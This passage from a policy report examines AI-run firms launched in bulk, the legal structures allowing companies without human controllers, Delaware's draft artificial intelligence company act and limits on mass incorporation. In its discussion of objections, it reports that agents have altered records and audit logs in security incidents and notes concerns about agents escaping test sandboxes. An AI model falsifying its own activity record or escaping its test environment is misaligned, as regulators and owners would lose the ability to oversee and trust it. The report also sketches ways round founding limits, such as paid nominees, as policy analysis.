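| Slow turnover | 0.1 | 1 in 5 | 0.02 | 230 years |
| Fast, and the trait prevents some of the extra deaths | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 | 9 years |
| Fast, and the trait prevents only the old kinds of death | 10 | 1 in 500 | 0.02 | 230 years |
| Fast, and the trait helps only after six months | 10 | 1 in 74,000 | 0.0001 | 34,000 years |

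Each death is less informative in all three fast cases, because v is lower than under slow turnover. Yet selection per year rises 25-fold in the first, stays the same in the second and almost disappears in the third. The last row assumes that the trait prevents two deaths a year per 100 firms older than six months and none among younger ones. With slow turnover, about 95 percent of firms are older than six months, so the delay hardly matters. At ten deaths per firm per year, fewer than 1 percent are that old, so the trait prevents almost no deaths.

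More frequent tests can make up for less informative ones. Suppose that the better firms gain money in 55 percent of months, as before, and that a launcher closes every firm that has lost money and copies the rest. If the launcher waits five months before doing this, it keeps 59 percent of the better firms and 50 percent of the ordinary ones, which raises the ratio of better firms to ordinary ones by 19 percent. Doing it every month raises the ratio by 10 percent each time, or 61 percent over five months. The monthly launcher is wrong about individual firms more often, since only 53 percent of the firms it closes are ordinary, compared with 55 percent for the launcher that waits. But it selects more strongly overall because it runs five rounds instead of one.

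This result depends on the assumptions that the advantage appears in the first month, that replacing half of all firms every month costs nothing, and that copies keep the trait.

### Separating luck from traits

Researchers can't easily measure luck among human-run firms, because no two are identical. They could measure it with copied AI-run firms, because firms built from one template and launched at different times differ mainly in their circumstances. The variation among those firms is a fair estimate of luck, and the variation between templates estimates what traits contribute. In the example with a 55 percent template and a 50 percent template, ignoring closures, the choice of template accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in firms' money after one year and 13 percent after five.

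Launching copies of one template at different times matters because, if they all opened in the same good month, a researcher would attribute their shared luck to the template.

Monthly balances would be more useful than closure dates. A launcher comparing average balances after a year would need only about a quarter as many firms to tell those two templates apart as one comparing survival rates. Balances would also allow a direct test of Levinthal's model, in which a firm with $6,000 is equally likely to close within a year whether it is one month or ten years old. If older firms closed less often than younger firms with the same balance, something other than accumulated luck would be protecting them.

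The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a launcher randomly turned a trait on or off in each new copy, such as an instruction to hold a reserve. The launcher would leave the firms open long enough for the trait to matter and record which ones closed and why. If a platform ban or a market crash happened during the experiment, the launcher could compare the two groups' death rates to see whether that shock had selected for the trait. Launchers already test advertisements this way, and a platform the size of Polsia would have enough firms to detect modest effects within months.

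## Whether incorporation rules can limit founding by software

In the early United States, founders who wanted a corporation had to persuade a state legislature to pass a special act for their company. The act usually fixed the company's purpose, capital and lifespan, and the time legislators had to pass these acts limited the number of corporations. In 1811, New York began to let manufacturers incorporate without a special act if they had at least five founders and no more than $100,000 of capital. Connecticut extended this to any lawful business in 1837, and other states followed. Under these general incorporation laws, an official who receives a correct form and the fee must register the company, however many already exist. Delaware now has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to Quinn.

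Rep. Pramila Jayapal wants to bring charters back for AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate. Smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. The framework isn't yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear whether a newsletter run by AI agents would need a charter.

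### Whether software can hold a company

Delaware law requires every director of a corporation to be human but doesn't require this of an LLC's manager. The argument about software and companies has therefore mostly been about LLCs.

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how an LLC could end up with no human owner. A founder forms the LLC and signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, requiring the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then withdraws as the only member (the legal term for an LLC's owner). Under the model act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. In another version, two LLCs own each other. The software does not have to be a legal person in either case, because the LLC already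 is one and the software only makes its decisions.

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up the idea in his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. He also thought governments could do little to stop them. American states don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can quickly move to another state to avoid rules. States also compete for registrations because they earn fees from them, so a ban in one state would mainly send registrations to other states.

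Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, replied the same year that existing law closes the gap. In his view, the statutes let an LLC go without members temporarily so that it can find a new one or wind up its affairs, and a court would not stretch them to keep a company running for no one's benefit. He would apply agency law, which holds people responsible for those who act on their behalf, to people who use software to act for them.

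Scherer is probably right about what a judge would do, but someone would first have to bring the case. A memberless LLC that files its papers and pays its fees gives the registrar no reason to look at it. If the registrar doesn't know who the members are, their departure changes nothing on the record. LoPucki's point about ignorance therefore holds even if Bayern misread the statutes.

An article on Technical.ly argues, by contrast, that an LLC operated by an AI would have to obey the law like any other, and that courts could order it to pay damages or stop an activity. The AI would also have a reason to follow the law, since business partners usually insist on liability insurance. These pressures work on a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but they don't work well on one of a thousand copies that holds $50 and closes after five weeks.

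Someone launching firms with software has little need for Bayern's method, because a member can sign the papers once and never look at the company again. The method matters most for closure, because it removes the owner, the person most likely to shut the firm down.

### Laws for DAOs and against AI persons

Quinn notes that several states have passed laws recognizing businesses governed through blockchain software. Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO register as an LLC and originally let its founders choose management by members or by algorithm. A DAO could choose the algorithm only if people could still update its programs. The law also dissolves a DAO that approves no proposal and takes no action for a year, which would have closed most of the DAOs in the studies described earlier.

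In 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit form for DAOs with at least 100 members. A program can't be a member, so in principle this limits founding by software, but as with the 20 token holders, one person could open enough accounts to meet the requirement.

These forms appeal to DAO members because operating without one is risky. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that large investors in Lido DAO were general partners, which would make each personally liable for its debts.

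Between 2022 and 2024, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. None of these laws stops an AI agent from running an LLC, because the LLC is the legal person and acts through the agent. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would address this more directly by barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers.

A ban in one state doesn't bind companies formed in another. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, including who may manage it, so an Ohio founder could form the company in Wyoming and keep selling to Ohioans.

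### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's plan would give AI-run companies their own legal form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and admit them one at a time. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) announced the plan in July. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which turns laws and regulations into software. The details are in a draft bill dated June 2, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

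An AI agent would manage an AIC, and the company would have exactly one member, which would supply the capital and receive the profits. The company could pursue any lawful business except banking, and its name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase that "AIC" abbreviates.

**Admission.** AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for approved participants. A committee with ten voting members would decide on applications, usually within 30 days, and approval would take six votes. Its voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. Applicants would have to describe the risks to the public, explain how they would wind down the test, and swear that they can shut off the agent. Each new product or service would need its own application, and rejected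 applicants could not appeal.

A company would also have to state its purpose in reasonable detail, and a member that knowingly let it go beyond that purpose would lose protection from the company's debts. An AIC formed to sell logo designs, for example, could not quietly expand into many other businesses. Legislatures put similar limits in the old charters.

The member would have to put in at least a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State, though the draft gives no figure. From then on, the company's assets would have to exceed its debts plus the minimum, and it could make no payment to the member that broke this rule. Every AIC would therefore have to hold a reserve, and selection could act only on differences in how much firms kept above the minimum.

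The agent would have to make a signed record of every action. The member would keep these records for at least two years after the test and show them to the state on request. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to tell them who is behind it, that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test ends, and where to complain.

The Secretary of State could suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the law, gone beyond its purpose or harmed Delaware's interests. The participant could appeal to the committee but no further. A creditor or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital. The AIC's member could close it at any time.

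The draft also blocks Bayern's method. An AIC without a member would have to dissolve, and its operating agreement could not change that. No AIC could own another AIC, which rules out the simplest ownership loop. But the draft allows Delaware LLCs as members, and nothing in it stops an AIC from owning an LLC that then applies for its own AIC. To prevent this, the committee would have to notice the arrangement and refuse the application.

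The sandbox would last 30 months and each test at most 24, so only companies admitted in the first six months could run a full-length test. The act would expire 36 months after passage unless legislators renewed it. If the state took the full six months the draft allows to start the program, the act would expire just as the sandbox closed. The committee's final report would be due up to six months after that, too late to inform a decision on renewal.

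Two provisions would make the program smaller than press coverage suggests. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to other companies but not to consumers. Under the same definition, a person could not apply directly and would first have to form an ordinary Delaware company.

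Each AIC would also owe a tax of $1,000 a year, in full even if it closed within weeks. At the earlier example's rate of one success in about 150 launches, the tax alone would add about $150,000 to the cost of each success. Someone who launches many firms and expects to discard most of them would therefore have no reason to register them as AICs.

### The case for a legal form, and the objections

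Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail, and that the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. Giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates a defined target for lawsuits and makes its conduct visible. Nay also argued in a 2023 essay that some states' laws already leave room for companies run entirely by software, so on his account the same activity would happen without supervision if there were no AIC.

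This argument has an unaddressed weakness. If people who want to run companies with AI would evade a ban, they could just as easily ignore an optional form that costs more than an LLC. The sandbox would then reveal only companies willing to be seen. Regulators could still learn something from it, and a tested form would make it easier to ban AI-run LLCs later, because legitimate businesses would have an alternative.

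The reason to choose an AIC is protection from liability, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who wrote most of the draft, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site. An ordinary LLC already protects its members from its debts, but courts sometimes set this protection aside when the company was merely the owner's instrument. The draft would rule out that argument, and arguments from agency law, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks the most likely result is an overly generous shield without a good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

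It is less clear whether the shield would work. Jenkins (2026), writing on a corporate law site, objects to protecting the owners of "Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, but also reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the form would give the intended protection.

The draft requires the member to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and it lets creditors enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC has $200,000 in assets, no debts and a required minimum of $50,000, and a customer wins a $1 million judgment against it. Its assets would have to exceed $1,050,000, so the member would owe it more than $850,000. But another section makes the company's debts solely its own. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and on one reading the member has less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC.

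Other critics doubt that anyone needs the form. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem" (WHYY, *Not putting brakes on*). Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company had asked for it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, argued that the state should hurry, citing the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which already lets AI agents use trading platforms. The example is weak, because an agent that trades through a bank presumably acts for an account holder whom the bank has identified.

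Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by a Canadian law firm, raises further objections. Much of company law depends on what people knew and intended, and an AIC may involve no human decision at all. The draft therefore presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its acts, but nobody knows how that would work in court. The threat of lawsuits is also only part of what keeps companies honest. Managers also fear losing their jobs, reputations and freedom, none of which an AI agent has.

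Fasken also raises the problem that, under the draft, the agent writes the activity record regulators would use to judge it. In recent security incidents, agents have altered records and audit logs. Fasken describes a further safeguard, built-in limits that the AI must check before each action, but the June draft does not include it. Callahan answered worries about agents escaping their test environments by comparing a technical sandbox to a firewall and a regulatory one to a fire code. The comparison is fair, but fire inspectors check the wiring themselves, while regulators would rely on a record written by the agent.

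The state's motives have drawn criticism too. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the program wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware's Department of State would not tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. The draft would also keep participants' submissions out of public records and exempt its committee's decisions from the usual court review.

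Revenue matters to Delaware, as LoPucki predicted. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees from companies registered in the state bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new kind of company as a huge benefit to that revenue. When the investor Mark Cuban suggested that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency pegged to a currency such as the dollar), Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" According to Fasken, Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away from Delaware by changing their own laws. So far, though, the competition has produced a proposal with more conditions than an ordinary LLC, not the race to the bottom that LoPucki feared. The conditions could be reduced if the AIC moves from the sandbox into permanent law, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes.

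In early December 2026 the bill was still a draft. In *IA Et CA* (2026), the December 3 French edition of the review, Fasken expects legislators to take it up when they return in January 2027. The bill would need approval from three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax.

Congress could still intervene. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents by November 9, saying he feared the form would protect powerful AI companies and let hidden interests shut out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*. Democrats have since won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will lose the chair in January. The law professor Martin Petrin would prefer a federal framework because it would stop states from outbidding one another, according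 to *Aucun humain aux commandes*.

### Limits already in force

Several existing rules already slow down anyone who founds many companies, including a launcher whose agents file through a service such as doola.

Since 2012, the US tax authority has issued only one EIN a day for each responsible party, who must be a person. One person can therefore obtain at most 365 EINs a year, and a launcher who wanted 10,000 in a year would need 28 people. This is the only rule discussed here that caps how many companies one person can found. However, an LLC with a single owner and no employees can usually do without an EIN and pay its federal income tax under the owner's number, although banks usually ask for an EIN anyway.

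When a company opens an account, US banks have to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it, and one person who controls it. The rule doesn't limit how many companies a person may own or control. But a bank, unlike a registrar, can refuse a customer's fiftieth shell company.

The federal government also briefly planned to keep a list of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most companies to report the people who own or control them to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which expected reports from about 32 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there. LoPucki had identified the fact that states don't know who controls companies as one of the main weaknesses. The list would have partly corrected this, and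 nothing has replaced it at the national level.

Britain, by contrast, raised its online incorporation fee from £12 to £50 in May 2024 and to £100 in February 2026. Since November 2025, new directors and controlling owners have also had to prove their identity to the companies register. British companies must have at least one human director, which rules out Bayern's method, though one person can direct any number of companies.

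Founders registered about 890,000 companies in the year to March 2024, the last full year when registration cost £12. They registered fewer the following year, though still more than 800,000. The higher fee may not account for all of the fall, because the registrar also began checking company addresses and rejecting doubtful filings in March 2024.

The 40 percent rise in new British software companies, described earlier, is stronger evidence because it came in the first half of 2026, when the identity checks had just begun and the fee doubled. The number might have risen faster without the new rules, but they did not stop a boom.

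The registration reforms described earlier would suggest that higher fees limit launchers more than ordinary founders, since an extra £50 hardly matters to someone opening one business. A launcher with £100,000 who spends £1 on each firm, plus the fee, could have founded about 7,700 firms when the fee was £12, but could found only about 990 now that it is £100. No public figure separates launchers from ordinary founders, so nobody can tell whether the new fee has had this effect.

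To make founding easier, the European Commission proposed a company form called EU Inc. in March 2026. Founders could set one up online within 48 hours for less than €100, with no minimum capital. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree to the proposal. Founding would take about as long and cost about as much as in Britain, but one filing would give access to 27 countries. If some national registers check founders less carefully than others, launchers will use those registers.

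### Limits per firm, limits per person, and ways around both

| Limit | What it counts | State of the rule in December 2026 | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK incorporation fee | Companies | £100, up from £12 in early 2024 | Register abroad, or run many businesses in one company |
| AIC capital and tax | Companies | Draft only | Form an ordinary LLC |
| One EIN a day | People | In force | Recruit more people, or run many businesses in one company |
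| US bank identity checks | People, without a cap | In force | Use crypto, or a bank abroad |
| UK identity checks | People, without a cap | In force for new directors | Register abroad |
| US ownership reports | People, without a cap | Domestic companies exempt since March 2025 | None needed |

A fee per company costs a launcher more than it costs a shopkeeper, but it is the easiest limit to avoid. A launcher with a thousand online shops could run them all as websites of one British company and pay £100 instead of £100,000, but one shop's creditors could then claim the money of all the others. Delaware's series LLC solves this problem, because one LLC can contain any number of protected series, each liable only for its own debts. Forming another protected series requires no filing with the state, so the number of businesses can grow without limit while the register records one company.

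An online business can incorporate abroad fairly easily. A Wyoming LLC with no office or staff in Britain can sell to British customers through a website without registering there. The German founders who set up 41,000 British companies in the 2000s show that people will incorporate abroad to save money, and agents make the paperwork simpler.

An agent can also operate without a company. The Automaton agents described earlier hold a cryptocurrency wallet and rent their own servers without approval from a registrar or bank. Having no company limits what they can do, because many business customers want a contract with a company, and most people pay through a bank or card network, which will want to know who receives the money. Stablecoins weaken the payment limit because they let agents take payment without a bank or card network, which is why Cuban's suggestion pairs them with AI agents.

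Limits per person are harder to avoid, because a launcher can copy firms but not people. The EIN rule is such a limit, but a weak one, since it allows 365 companies a year, more than almost any honest founder needs. A launcher could also pay people to lend their names. At $100 each, the 28 people needed to form 10,000 companies in a year would cost $2,800, or 28 cents a company. They would be answerable for companies they had never seen, and courts could make that expensive for them, but a launcher might find enough people who didn't understand the risk.

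A government that wanted to discourage launchers without hurting other founders could charge a fee that rises with the number of companies one person controls. The first three might cost £100 each and every further one £1,000. A shopkeeper with one company would pay £100, and a person who created a thousand would pay almost £1 million. The register would have to know who controls each company, including companies owned through other companies. Britain is collecting that information now. The United States passed a law to collect it but later exempted nearly every company the law covered.
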